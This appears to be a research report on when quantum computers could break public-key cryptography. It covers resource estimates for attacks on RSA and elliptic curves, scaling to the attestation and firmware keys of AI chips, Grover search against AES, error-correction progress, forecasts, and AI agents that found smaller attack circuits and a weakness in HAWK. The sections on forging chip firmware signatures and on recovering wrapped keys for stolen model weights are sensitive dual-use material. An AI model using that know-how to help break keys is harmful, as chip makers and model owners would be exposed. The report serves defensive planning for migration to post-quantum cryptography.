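The saving between 2019 and 2025 came from better algorithms and denser error correction. The hardware assumptions were the same. Earlier methods had to hold numbers as long as the key. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher showed that a quantum computer could instead compute the result's remainder modulo one small prime at a time and add each remainder's contribution to a short running total. Gidney's version uses 21-bit primes and keeps only the leading 33 bits of the total. Dropping the lower bits makes the repeating pattern slightly irregular, but he shows that the algorithm still finds the period.

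The 2024 method needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which would have made it impractically slow. Gidney cut that number more than a hundredfold and published code that anyone can test. His estimate uses the same physical assumptions as the 20-million-qubit estimate but needs fewer than one-twentieth of the qubits. He saw no way to cut the qubit count by another factor of ten without changing those assumptions.

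Webster and colleagues saved roughly that factor nine months later by changing an assumption. They replaced the surface code with more general quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes. Each check still involves only a few qubits, but these need not be adjacent, which allows one block to hold many logical qubits. The largest code that Cain and colleagues analysed stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 data qubits, with a code distance of up to 24. Surface codes of distance 24 would need 576 data qubits for each logical qubit, or about 850,000 for all 1,480.

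The long links are hard to build on a superconducting chip, where every qubit has a fixed position. Babbush and colleagues point out that the Pinnacle design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, in a layout that doesn't fit on a flat surface. They also write that its codes have not been simulated extensively and lack efficient decoders, the programs that use the checks to work out which errors have occurred. They think half a million qubits with simpler connections are probably easier to build than 100,000 connected as Pinnacle requires. Babbush works at Google, which is developing machines of the simpler kind, so this opinion is not neutral, but the objections are specific and the Pinnacle paper does not resolve them.

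Atoms are better suited to such codes because lasers can move them next to one another during the computation. But they are slower. Cain and colleagues assume one round of checks per millisecond, a thousand times slower than for superconducting qubits, although a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds per round. They extrapolated their lowest error rates from simulations with noisier qubits, because the rates they need are too low to simulate directly. Laboratories have demonstrated many of the components separately, but nobody has combined them at this scale.

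The 10,000-atom machine in the title would also be very slow. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that it would take three years to break a 256-bit curve and 120 years to break RSA-2048. The 10-day figure comes from a different, faster design. Maria Violaris of Oxford Quantum Circuits, who did not take part in the work, told the magazine that the small design mostly relies on things laboratories have already shown separately, while the fast one depends on "more speculative assumptions that need future innovation".

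The number of qubits needed depends heavily on the design, as the Pinnacle and Oratomic estimates show. At the same error rate and the same slow speed of one round per millisecond, Webster and colleagues' Pinnacle design would need 9.5 million qubits to factor an RSA-2048 key in a month, while Oratomic's would need 102,000 atoms and 97 days. The longer run time explains only a small part of the difference. Most of it comes from Oratomic's denser codes and its assumption that the machine can carry out many logical operations on them in parallel.

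IonQ's result comes more from shorter circuits than from new codes. Häner and colleagues started from openly published work by Schrottenloher and reduced the attack on a 256-bit curve to about 40 million Toffoli gates. They also made one of the most resource-intensive operations 31 times faster. Each attempt takes 26 days and has a 63% chance of success, so an attacker should expect to need about 41 days.

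The cat-qubit estimate has the most demanding single requirement. A cat qubit stores 0 and 1 as two opposite states of an electromagnetic field. Adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. If bit flips are rare enough to ignore, the error-correcting code has to correct only phase flips and can be much smaller. But to break RSA-2048, Pappalardo and colleagues' design needs a qubit that goes about 100 years without a bit flip. They acknowledge that even the two months required for a smaller test problem is far beyond anything yet measured. If bit flips happened about once an hour, they estimate the machine would need some 45,000 qubits. Doubling the phase-flip rate would matter less, raising the total from 22,593 to 25,673.

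The later machines in the table need fewer physical qubits partly because they use qubits that are harder to make or connect, so the physical counts don't form a single downward trend. The logical counts are firmer, since four of these studies, covering three kinds of hardware, arrived at between 1,200 and 1,500 logical qubits for either RSA-2048 or a 256-bit curve. For planning, the best-supported physical figures are still just under a million superconducting qubits for RSA-2048 and just under half a million for a 256-bit curve.

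### The circuits Google kept secret

Researchers in this field normally publish their circuits, but Babbush and colleagues published only estimates of the resources theirs would need. They argued that attackers could use a detailed design, while vulnerable systems would take years to fix. They still released the estimates because defenders who overestimate the difficulty of an attack may wait too long. To make the estimates credible, they also released a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

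The team wrote a program that takes the secret circuit as input and tests whether it adds points on secp256k1 correctly for 9,000 random inputs. The program derives these inputs by hashing the circuit, so the team could not choose easy ones. Other software then produced a proof that a circuit of the stated size had passed this test. A published SHA-256 fingerprint ties the proof to one circuit.

The proof covers point addition, which takes most of the computing resources, and shows that the circuit is right on most inputs. Shor's algorithm can tolerate errors on the rest. Going from point addition to the full attack is standard, but the proof doesn't cover the estimates of half a million physical qubits and a run time of minutes, which depend on the usual hardware assumptions. In April 2026 Babbush and colleagues issued a second version of the paper to fix a software bug that had made it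 possible to break the proof's soundness, the property that stops anyone from proving a false claim.

Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubted that secrecy would achieve much. He wrote on his blog that other groups might soon find the smaller circuit once they knew it existed. Żarski and colleagues report that an independent and fully open design with similar resource requirements for point addition appeared that June. It justified Aaronson's doubt and also gives readers a reason to believe Google's figures without relying on the proof.

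### Scaling to the keys in AI chips

NVIDIA's attestation uses a 384-bit curve, P-384, while the estimates in the table are for 256 bits. Scaling Google's smaller circuit gives a rough idea of the difference:

1. *Logical qubits.* Babbush and colleagues report that the number grows in proportion to the key length. The key is 1.5 times as long, so 1,200 becomes 1,800.
2. *Toffoli gates.* These grow faster, because a longer key needs more point additions and each addition handles longer numbers. Gu, Ye and colleagues costed one method at both lengths and found 1.33 billion gates for 256 bits and 4.20 billion for 384, a ratio of 3.16. Their circuit is much less efficient than Google's, but the ratio should be similar. Applied to Google's 90 million gates, it gives about 284 million.
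3. *Run time.* Google allows 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate. For 284 million gates that comes to 71 minutes.
4. *Physical qubits.* Half a million becomes 750,000. The longer run also needs better protection against errors. If the code distance rose from 25 to 27 or 29, each logical qubit would take 16 to 33% more physical ones, for a total of up to about a million.

P-384 uses a different prime from secp256k1, so the exact figure would differ, but this estimate is probably right to within about a factor of two. Applying the same ratio to IonQ's 26-day figure for slower hardware gives about 81 days.

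Moving from a 256-bit to a 384-bit elliptic curve gives very little extra protection against a quantum computer. It makes the best general attack on ordinary computers 2^64 times harder, but a quantum attack would take only about three times as long and need a machine perhaps twice as large.

The H100 checks its firmware with 3,072-bit RSA keys. Gidney estimates that breaking a key of this length would take 2,043 logical qubits and 19 billion Toffoli gates, but gives no physical estimate. Applying his 2,048-bit method to the longer key gives roughly 1.2 million physical qubits and a runtime of two to three weeks. Breaking P-384 would take a machine nearly as large but only about one-seventieth as many gates. If NVIDIA has moved its newer firmware signatures from RSA to P-384, as their lengths suggest, the change has made them quicker to forge on a quantum computer.

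### Grover's algorithm and AES

AES has no known repeating pattern for Shor's algorithm to find, so an attacker has to search for the key. The best general quantum method for searching is Grover's algorithm. It starts by giving each of the N possible keys the same amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of measuring that key. Each step then tests every key against some known data, reverses the sign of the correct key's amplitude, and reflects all the amplitudes about their average.

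With four keys, every amplitude starts at 1/2. Reversing the sign of the correct key's amplitude makes it −1/2 and lowers the average of the four to 1/4. Reflection then replaces each amplitude with twice the average minus itself. The correct key gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the others get 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so a single step finds the key with certainty. With a larger number of keys, N, the correct key's amplitude starts at 1/√N and at first grows by about 2/√N per step. The search takes about (π/4)√N steps, compared with an average of N/2 guesses for an ordinary search.

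Grover's algorithm needs about 1.4 × 10^19 steps to find an AES-128 key. That is far fewer than the 2^128 possible keys, but the steps have to run one after another on the same machine. Stopping early is inefficient because the probability of finding the key is the square of its amplitude, so a machine that completes a tenth of the steps has only about a 2.4% chance of success.

Adding machines helps much less than it would in an ordinary search. If M machines divide the keys among them, each has N/M keys to search and needs (π/4)√(N/M) steps. The time falls only by a factor of √M, so a hundred machines finish ten times sooner but together do ten times as much work as one machine.

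Suppose that one step takes a millisecond. This is fast for a fault-tolerant machine, since every step must run all ten rounds of AES-128 and then undo them. At the 10-microsecond reaction time that Google assumes, a millisecond leaves room for only 100 operations in sequence. The search would then take:

- 1.4 × 10^19 steps × 0.001 seconds = 1.4 × 10^16 seconds, or about 460 million years on one machine
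- (460 million)², or about 2 × 10^17 machines, to finish in one year

Żarski and colleagues cite an estimate that a quantum computer would need 2,953 logical qubits to break AES-128, twice as many as for RSA-2048. Even if each step of the search took a microsecond, finishing in a year would require about 200 billion such machines.

AES-256 has 2^256 possible keys, and a quantum search for the right one needs about 2.7 × 10^38 steps. At one millisecond per step, one machine would take about 8 × 10^27 years. To finish in one year, an attacker would need about 7 × 10^55 machines, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

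The US standards agency NIST measures the difficulty of an attack by multiplying its number of gates by the number of steps it must run in sequence. The threshold for NIST's lowest category of post-quantum security, which corresponds to searching for an AES-128 key, is 2^157. Kim and colleagues calculate 2^65.6 for breaking P-521, a curve even longer than the one in NVIDIA's chips. On this scale, AES-128 is about 2^91 times harder to break than P-521.

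Advice on key length is still cautious. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues, like many others, say that Grover's algorithm halves the security of a symmetric key, so prudent designers should double its length. This rule is simple and safe, but it ignores how hard it is to divide the search among machines. NIST still approves AES-128, while several other agencies recommend AES-256 for data that must stay secret for a long time. NVIDIA already uses AES-256 between processor and GPU. All of this assumes that nobody finds a weakness in AES itself, which would be a danger with or without a quantum computer.

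Hash functions are similarly safe. To replace firmware without changing its measurement, an attacker would have to find a second input with the same SHA-384 fingerprint. Grover's algorithm would need about 2^192 steps for this, far more than for AES-256. Żarski and colleagues list only 2^85 steps for recovering an input to the shorter SHA-256, but that appears to be a mistake. Recovering an input from its fingerprint would take about 2^128 steps, and 2^85 is the theoretical number of steps for finding any two inputs that share a fingerprint. Babbush and colleagues also do not consider inverting a hash with Grover's algorithm a credible threat.

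An attacker who steals model weights encrypted with AES-128 or AES-256 would gain nothing useful by attacking the cipher with a quantum computer. A recorded key exchange would be a much easier target. If the owner wrapped the AES key using P-384, a fast quantum computer could recover the AES key in about an hour, and a slower one in a few months, regardless of the key's length.

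## When a code-breaking quantum computer might exist

In 2026 no quantum computer is close to breaking a key that people use. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the risk to Bitcoin and Ethereum, puts the best machines at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical ones. The smallest published design for attacking a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 10,000 physical qubits. The gap in error correction is wider. An attack has to protect more than a thousand logical qubits through millions of rounds of checks, while the most accurate experiments so far have protected one or two for 20 to 30 rounds.

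### The best results so far

Error correction works only if the physical error rate is below a threshold. Below it, each increase of 2 in code distance, such as from 3 to 5, divides the logical error rate by a suppression factor. This factor is roughly the threshold divided by the physical error rate, so better qubits make each increase more effective.

Google's superconducting chip Willow has 105 qubits. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) gives its suppression factor as 2.14, and Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* reports 772 logical errors per million rounds of checks. Other groups have since reported error suppression on a cloud-accessible IBM chip (*Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory*, 2026) and entanglement between logical qubits (*Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor*, 2026).

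Trapped ions now have much lower error rates. Helios, built by the US-British company Quantinuum, holds 98 barium ions and can bring any two together. According to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026), its two-qubit operations typically fail about 8 times in 10,000, and moving the ions adds errors at a somewhat lower rate. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues stored one logical qubit on Helios for 20 rounds of error correction at each of three code distances (*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, 2026). Logical errors fell from 550 per million rounds at distance 3 to 38 at distance 5 and 5 at distance 7, a suppression factor of about 12. The distance-7 figure is based on three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be nearly twice as high.

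The distance-7 test used 73 of the 98 ions, which left too few for a second logical qubit. Lavasani and colleagues therefore tested operations on two logical qubits at distance 5, where each operation failed about 70 times per million. Their longest sequences had 209 operations and 29 rounds of checks. All of these were Clifford operations, a limited set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. Shor's algorithm also needs Toffoli gates, and therefore magic states, which the team has not yet produced at this quality.

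A month earlier, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) had used a denser code on the same machine, storing two logical qubits in 20 ions (*Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*). Each operation failed about 280 times per million attempts, less than a quarter of the rate for unprotected ions.

The largest of these error-correction experiments used neutral atoms. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) describes a 448-atom system that ran below the threshold, used dozens of layers of error correction, and combined logical operations with magic states.

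Some announced results involve many more logical qubits. IBM (2026) reported a computation with 70 of them, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, the simplest gates that need magic states. But IBM used its code to detect errors rather than correct them, which is easier. If a short run contains an error, a user can discard it and try again. Berthusen and colleagues, for example, cut their logical error rate about fivefold by discarding the least certain 0.4% of their 20-round runs. At that rejection rate, a computation lasting millions of rounds would practically never finish.

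### How far that is from an attack

IonQ's *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint for Breaking 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Signatures* (2026) gives the most detailed requirements, for a trapped-ion design. The computation would run for 25.7 days, with each round of checks taking 29.5 milliseconds, which comes to about 75 million rounds. An error could occur in any of the 1,457 logical qubits in each round, giving about 110 billion opportunities for error, so the logical error rate per qubit per round has to be below about 1 in 100 billion.

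| Measure | Best demonstrated | Attack on a 256-bit curve |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits in error-correction experiments | 98 ions, 105 superconducting qubits, 448 atoms | 19,397 ions or just under 500,000 superconducting qubits |
| Two-qubit error rate | About 0.08% (Helios) | About 0.1% in most estimates |
| Logical qubits | At most about 100 | 1,200 to 1,457 |
| Logical errors per round | 5 in a million | Below about 1 in 100 billion |
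| Rounds of checks in one run | 29 on Helios, dozens with atoms | About 75 million |
| Gates that need magic states | 468 T gates, with error detection | 39 to 90 million Toffoli gates |

Quantinuum's Helios already meets the usual assumption about two-qubit errors, though only with 98 ions. Its logical error rate is about 500,000 times too high. At a suppression factor of 12, six more steps in code distance would close that gap, but they would require many more ions. Quantinuum projects that 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion would take about 30,000 physical qubits, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). At that ratio of 300 physical qubits per logical qubit, IonQ's 1,457 logical qubits would take about 440,000 ions. IonQ estimates only 19,397 because it uses much denser codes, which nobody has yet run at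 that scale.

Superconducting machines need better qubits as well as more of them. Gidney's million-qubit design for RSA-2048 uses a code distance of 25 and requires a logical error rate of 10^-15. With qubits as good as Willow's, increasing the distance from 7 to 25 would divide the error rate by about 900, to around 10^-6, which is still close to a billion times too high.

### What the companies promise

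The companies building these machines expect to close the gap quickly. They have customers and investors to attract, so their dates are sales claims as well as engineering plans.

- IonQ promises a fault-tolerant machine with 10,000 physical qubits in 2027 and says its attack design matches the scale of its roadmap for about 2028. Its chief executive, Niccolo de Masi, predicted in January 2026 that a code-breaking machine would arrive by the end of the current US administration, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How to Prepare Your Organization for Q-Day*.
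- QuEra, which builds neutral-atom machines, and Amazon Web Services plan a system called Libra for 2028, with hundreds of logical qubits and one million operations. Perera (2026), in *The Quantum Reckoning*, sets this beside IBM's plans.
- IBM plans Starling for 2029, with 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates. It expects Blue Jay, with about 2,000 logical qubits, after 2033.
- Quantinuum (2026) expects Apollo, a fault-tolerant successor to Helios, to be available by 2029.

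IonQ's attack uses about 40 times as many Toffoli gates as the total number of operations Libra could run. Starling might manage enough gates but would have only about a seventh of the logical qubits the attack needs. So if IBM keeps to its schedule, its first machine large enough to attack elliptic curves will be Blue Jay, at least five years after IonQ's date. IonQ's date is hard to reconcile with current hardware. Helios has 98 ions, and a builder would have to double that number every three or four months to reach 19,397 by the end of 2028, while also improving the logical error rate.

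### Surveys and forecasts

The best-known survey comes from the Global Risk Institute, a research body for the financial sector. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely someone was to build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. The average answer was 28 to 49% within 10 years and 51 to 70% within 15. According to security consultant Marin Ivezic's critical review of the survey, PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), 92% of the experts put the chance within 20 years at about even or better.

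Each average is a range because the experts chose bands of probability, not exact figures. One who ticked "neither likely nor unlikely" counts as 30% in the low average and 70% in the high one. The previous edition, Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, had 32 respondents and a 10-year range of 19 to 34%. (PostQuantum gives the lower figure as 14%, which seems to be the high estimate for five years.)

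Ivezic argues that in such a small group, two or three people changing bands could change the average strikingly. But moving one person from the band that ends at 30% to the one that ends at 70% adds only 1.5 points to the high estimate, so it would take about ten such moves to explain its 15-point rise. The change in who answered may explain some of the rise. His other criticisms are harder to answer. None of the respondents was based in China, and the survey closed before the much lower resource estimates of early 2026. Mosca and Piani also work for evolutionQ, which sells quantum-safe products, as they disclose in the 2024 report.

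The 24-hour condition matters more for chip makers. Of the RSA-2048 estimates described in the previous section, only the oldest would meet it. Gidney's machine takes five days, so it wouldn't count, although a forger could easily wait that long. The survey also left out elliptic curves. David Shaw, chief analyst at the research firm GQI, thinks they will be broken much earlier than RSA-2048 and calls the usual focus on RSA "materially misguided".

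Other forecasts extrapolate from hardware trends. A model from Project Eleven (2026), a company that sells post-quantum tools, gives a baseline date of 2033, with an optimistic case of 2030 and a pessimistic one of 2042. Forrester's *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely* forecasts a code-breaking machine by 2030. In early 2026, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of a useful quantum computer by 2030 at roughly 40%, but a machine could be useful in chemistry long before it could break a key.

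### Why Google chose 2029

Many official dates are deadlines for replacing cryptography. British, Canadian and US agencies have mostly planned to finish by 2035. In March 2026 Google set itself a deadline of 2029, and several outlets took this as a forecast. ITPro's *Google just revised its ‘Q-Day’ timeline* said quantum computers could break existing encryption within three years.

Google said the new timeline "reflects migration needs" given progress in hardware, error correction and resource estimates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Quantum Computing Threat to Encryption Is Closer Than Expected, Warns Google*. It added that digital signatures have to change before a CRQC exists. A deadline chosen on that basis should fall somewhat before the earliest date that is a serious concern. It suggests that Google takes the possibility of a machine around 2030 seriously, but not that Google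 expects one then. Mark Pecen, who chairs a quantum technology committee at the European standards body ETSI, described the change as a move from predicting the date to "managing pre-Q-day risk".

### The case for a later date

The sceptics' best argument is that nobody has tested error correction under the conditions a long attack would face. It works well when faults affect a few qubits at a time, but a burst that hits many at once can overwhelm it. On Helios, Lavasani and colleagues found that check results were correlated only within a round and between neighbouring rounds, which is encouraging, but their storage runs lasted only 20 rounds. A fault that upset the whole machine once a day could easily go unnoticed in tests that short, but would occur about 26 times during IonQ's attack.

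The decoder also has to keep up with the machine, because operations that use magic states depend on its output. Lavasani and colleagues did all their decoding afterwards, and their main decoder is generally too slow for live use. They also tried neural networks, which made more errors at distance 5 but took only 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds per round on an NVIDIA H100, fast enough for an ion-based machine. A superconducting machine with a round every microsecond would need a decoder hundreds of times faster. Engineers have built real-time decoders into superconducting hardware, but Google obtained Willow's main distance-7 result with offline decoding.

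The machine's size is another obstacle. Dolev Bluvstein, who led the Harvard experiment, told the Gazette that many technical challenges remained on the way to millions of qubits. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, an outside researcher quoted by The Vanguard USA, said it remained to be seen whether error rates would stay as low when logical qubits ran more complex operations.

Past expectations also give reason for caution. The Global Risk Institute's respondents in 2019 to 2021 gave higher odds of a code-breaking machine by the mid-2030s than those in 2025, and estimates dropped in between. Mosca and Piani attribute the drop to the pandemic, when investors became more cautious and some research programmes paused. Microsoft is pursuing topological qubits, which should in theory resist most noise, but Cloudflare points out that the chip it announced in early 2025 could not yet compute anything.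 Samuel Jaques, who tracks quantum hardware at the University of Waterloo, called Willow "more or less where we should expect to be, and maybe a bit late".

Researchers who expect a machine sooner reply that none of these problems is known to be fundamental. In his survey response, Bill Coish of McGill University listed the weaknesses of each type of hardware, including lost photons, poor links between superconducting chips and slow atoms. He judged them mainly engineering problems and expected someone to break RSA within 15 to 20 years. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who did not work on Helios, said in Quantinuum's press release that a scaled-up Helios could be reliable enough for useful computation with fewer than a million physical qubits.

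The sceptics' arguments about 2028 are much stronger than their opponents'. Their arguments against 2035 are weaker, because a suppression factor of 12 leaves engineers far less to do than Willow's factor of 2 did, and they would have nine years to find and fix rare faults.

### Better warning signs than factoring records

The largest number that anyone has factored on a quantum computer "without cheating" is 15, according to Cloudflare. Waiting for the record to reach, say, 100 bits before worrying about 2,048 would be risky, because the hard step is building reliable logical qubits at all. After that, the number of logical qubits needed grows only in proportion to the length of the number being factored. Gidney's method needs about 1.5 times as many for a key 1.5 times as long, so a machine able to factor 1,024-bit numbers, beyond any public result on ordinary computers, would already have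 about half the logical qubits required for RSA-2048.

Cloudflare says that even conservative estimates have quantum computers breaking RSA-2048 less than three years after they first beat ordinary computers at factoring. Petrie and Aarne allow up to four years just to add new security hardware to AI chip designs. A chip maker that waits until quantum computers are better at factoring before starting this work could therefore be too late.

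Ivezic proposes tracking three quantities instead: how many logical qubits a machine has, how many operations it can perform before failing, and how fast it performs them. Given the present gaps, these results would be especially informative:

- Magic states that improve with code distance, used in a computation with live decoding. Lavasani and colleagues name this as the natural next step.
- A logical qubit that survives for days. This would show whether rare bursts of errors set a limit.
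- A hundred or more corrected logical qubits completing a million operations, which is roughly what QuEra and Amazon promise for 2028.
- A dense code of the kind IonQ and Oratomic rely on, running at full size with the predicted error rate. This would make their estimates of 10,000 to 20,000 qubits much more credible.

These signs help only if the builders publish them, which a secret government programme would not do.

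### Why the dates differ so much

| Source | Date | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| IonQ | About 2028 | A machine of the size needed for a 256-bit curve |
| Forrester | By 2030 | Breaking mainstream public-key cryptography |
| Project Eleven | 2033 (range 2030 to 2042) | A CRQC |
| Mosca and Piani | 28–49% by about 2035, 51–70% by about 2040 | RSA-2048 in under 24 hours |
| German cyber agency BSI, cited by PostQuantum | Within 15 years, possibly 10 | A CRQC |
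| Cloudflare | 2039 to 2052 | RSA-2048 on superconducting qubits |
| Quantum Threat Tracker, default settings | 2051 | RSA-2048 |

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from the assumed size of the machine. Cloudflare's "wild guess" was that Google could double its physical qubits every 18 months. At that rate, Google would reach 100,000 qubits in 2039, one million in 2045 and 20 million in 2052. The Quantum Threat Tracker, a forecasting tool described by Britain's energy system operator, NESO, seems to use the older, larger estimates. NESO reports that one recent algorithm needs about 3.5 times fewer qubits than the leading estimate, which suggests that the leading estimate is near 20 million and the algorithm still needs millions. PostQuantum considers the tool's default timeline too conservative.

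The estimated date depends just as much on the assumed rate of growth. If Google doubled its qubits every year instead of every 18 months, it would reach a million in about 2038, seven years sooner. Error-corrected machines don't yet have a long enough record for anyone to choose between these rates. The forecasts made before November 2026 also could not include the effect of the AI results announced that month.

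The first attacks may also be slow and rare. R Street Institute's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration in the United States* predicts that early machines will be scarce and that their owners will reserve them for the most valuable targets, even if each key takes months to break. A chip maker's root key is one such target. The date that matters to the chip maker is therefore when the first slow machine can break a single P-384 or RSA-3072 key, which could be years before anyone can break RSA-2048 in a day.

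## How AI research could bring quantum attacks forward

AI systems now do some of the research that determines how large a quantum computer has to be to break cryptography. They have improved the decoders for error correction and the circuits for Shor's algorithm. They have also found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, which an attacker could exploit without a quantum computer. AI has helped most where a program can quickly check each proposed answer, which is not possible for a new quantum chip.

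### Neural-network decoders

An error-corrected quantum computer repeats its checks every round, but noise can corrupt the checks too. A decoder therefore uses the pattern of detection events, which are checks whose result differs from the previous round, to infer whether errors have flipped the logical qubit. The standard method, matching, pairs up the events to find a likely set of errors that caused them. It is fast, but it can miss errors that tend to occur together.

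A neural network learns the task from examples. Researchers simulate millions of noisy runs and record whether the logical qubit flipped in each. The network takes the detection events from a run and outputs the probability of a flip, and training adjusts it to match the recorded results as closely as possible. Researchers can then train it further on data from a real chip so that it learns that chip's particular faults.

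Google's original AlphaQubit was more accurate than matching, but the benefit depended on the chip. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) gives its logical error rates on the older Sycamore processor as 2.90% at distance 3 and 2.75% at distance 5, so the larger code hardly helped. For what appears to be the newer Willow chip, *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* gives a suppression factor of 2.18, compared with 2.04 for matching. Over the nine steps from distance 7 to distance 25, that difference would cut the logical error rate by about 45%. AlphaQubit also took about 24 microseconds to decode each round, while a superconducting machine produces a round every microsecond.

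AlphaQubit 2 is much faster than its predecessor. Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025) report in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* that the full version decodes a round in under 100 microseconds, which is fast enough for quantum computers that use atoms or ions as qubits. A smaller version takes less than a microsecond per round for surface codes up to distance 11, but at that distance it makes about twice as many errors as the full version. Gidney's million-qubit design uses distance 25. According to The Quantum Insider's *Google Researcher Lowers Quantum Bar to Crack RSA Encryption* (2025), it also needs a control system that reacts within 10 microseconds. Senior and colleagues report only that their decoders' delay stays below 500 microseconds.

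In simulations at distance 23, the full version of AlphaQubit 2 made 7.3 logical errors per 100 billion rounds, close to the rate of the best slow decoder. But the simulated qubits improved on Willow's by about as much as Willow's improved on Sycamore's. On real data from Willow, AlphaQubit 2 was only about as accurate as its predecessor. If it is already near the best possible accuracy for the surface code, as the simulations suggest, most further gains will have to come from better qubits.

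Work in 2026 has focused on speed and other codes. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) divides the record of checks into time windows that several processors can decode at once, and trains the network so that neighbouring windows give compatible answers. *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (2026) presents Cascade, a network whose layers follow the geometry of the code. It works on surface codes and bivariate bicycle codes, a family of dense qLDPC codes. Cascade made fewer logical errors than earlier decoders. With Cascade, the code size needed for a very low error rate also grows more slowly than the usual formula predicts.

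Cascade could affect the size of the machine more than AlphaQubit 2 does. Babbush and colleagues objected to the Pinnacle design partly because its dense codes lacked efficient decoders, and Cascade weakens that objection for at least one family of such codes. Its lowest error rates, around one in 100 billion, are far too low to confirm on today's machines.

### Smaller attack circuits

*Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) explains why attack circuits suit AI search. An ordinary computer cannot check an arbitrary quantum circuit with more than about 40 qubits. But the arithmetic that dominates Shor's algorithm uses reversible versions of ordinary logic gates, so a single input number produces a single output number, and an ordinary computer can simulate the circuit gate by gate. An AI agent can therefore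 change a circuit, find out within seconds whether it still works and how many gates it needs, and try again.

A public competition took this approach to the elliptic-curve attack, using the test program that Google had released with its secret circuit. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 100 participants and their AI agents worked on point addition. The score was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July 2026 it had fallen 86.1%, from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion.

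The starting circuit was about 3.6 times worse than Google's, so the gain over the best earlier work is smaller than the gain over the starting circuit. The competition also supplied one of the two points as ordinary data, while the full attack needs it in superposition. Long and colleagues built a version that takes the point in superposition. Its score, adjusted for occasional failures, is 1.961 billion, about a third below Google's 2.993 billion, though they warn that the two counts follow different conventions.

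The largest reduction in gates for RSA-2048 comes from Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, dated 22 November 2026. They started from Gidney's method, which does a lookup in a separate table for each of about 20,000 small primes. The position to look up is the same for every prime, and a quantum lookup needs no more gates when it returns more data. One lookup can therefore serve many primes, up to 24 in their main designs. They also cut the division step from 504 gates per prime to 238 and simplified the final addition.

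OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated the main improvements, while the researchers kept the goal and the tests outside its control. They needed varied tests to catch errors. One faulty design passed because the test's 624 primes divided evenly into batches of 13, and a test with an incomplete last batch exposed the error.

| RSA-2048 circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney, published settings | 1,435 | 6.39 billion |
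| Gidney, settings with fewest gates | 1,863 | 4.49 billion |
| Li and colleagues, small version | 1,359 | 4.58 billion |
| Li and colleagues, medium version | 1,548 | 2.54 billion |
| Li and colleagues, fewest gates at Gidney's precision | 2,485 | 0.96 billion |

(The table uses Li and colleagues' counts, which include 36 temporary qubits that Gidney's formula leaves out.)

The headline reduction of 78.6% compares the last row with the second. The circuit that achieves it needs 1,050 more logical qubits than Gidney's published settings. Even if all of them could be kept in his dense storage, at 430 physical qubits each, they would add about 450,000 physical qubits to a machine of just under 900,000. The small version uses 28% fewer gates and 5% fewer qubits than the published settings.

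Li and colleagues did not estimate physical qubits or run time. Their wide lookups need almost 90 of the simpler two-qubit gates for each Toffoli gate, compared with about 13 in their smallest circuit. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, Sharma and Lau (2026) independently arrived at shared lookups and used 46% fewer gates than the best version of Gidney's method that fits in the same 1,806 qubits. They found that wide sharing speeds up a surface-code machine but slows a compact neutral-atom one.

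Elliptic-curve circuits show a similar pattern. Claude models built the circuits for *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) under the researchers' direction. The paper also lists earlier designs. Among designs with about 1,450 logical qubits, the number of Toffoli gates fell from Google's upper limit of 70 million in March 2026 to 39.3 million in Häner and colleagues' September design and 27.5 million in one from Initio Intelligence. If IonQ's run time fell in proportion to the number of gates, its 26-day attack would take about 18 days on a machine of the same size.

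### Attacks on the algorithms themselves

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, and used a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice to speed up the search for the private key. Several copies of the model worked together on it, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy dismissed the symmetry idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The researcher who supervised them was trained in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave organisational advice.

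Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost around $100,000. The attack lowered the estimated work of breaking HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Larger versions are still impractical to break, and the attack does not carry over to other lattice schemes.

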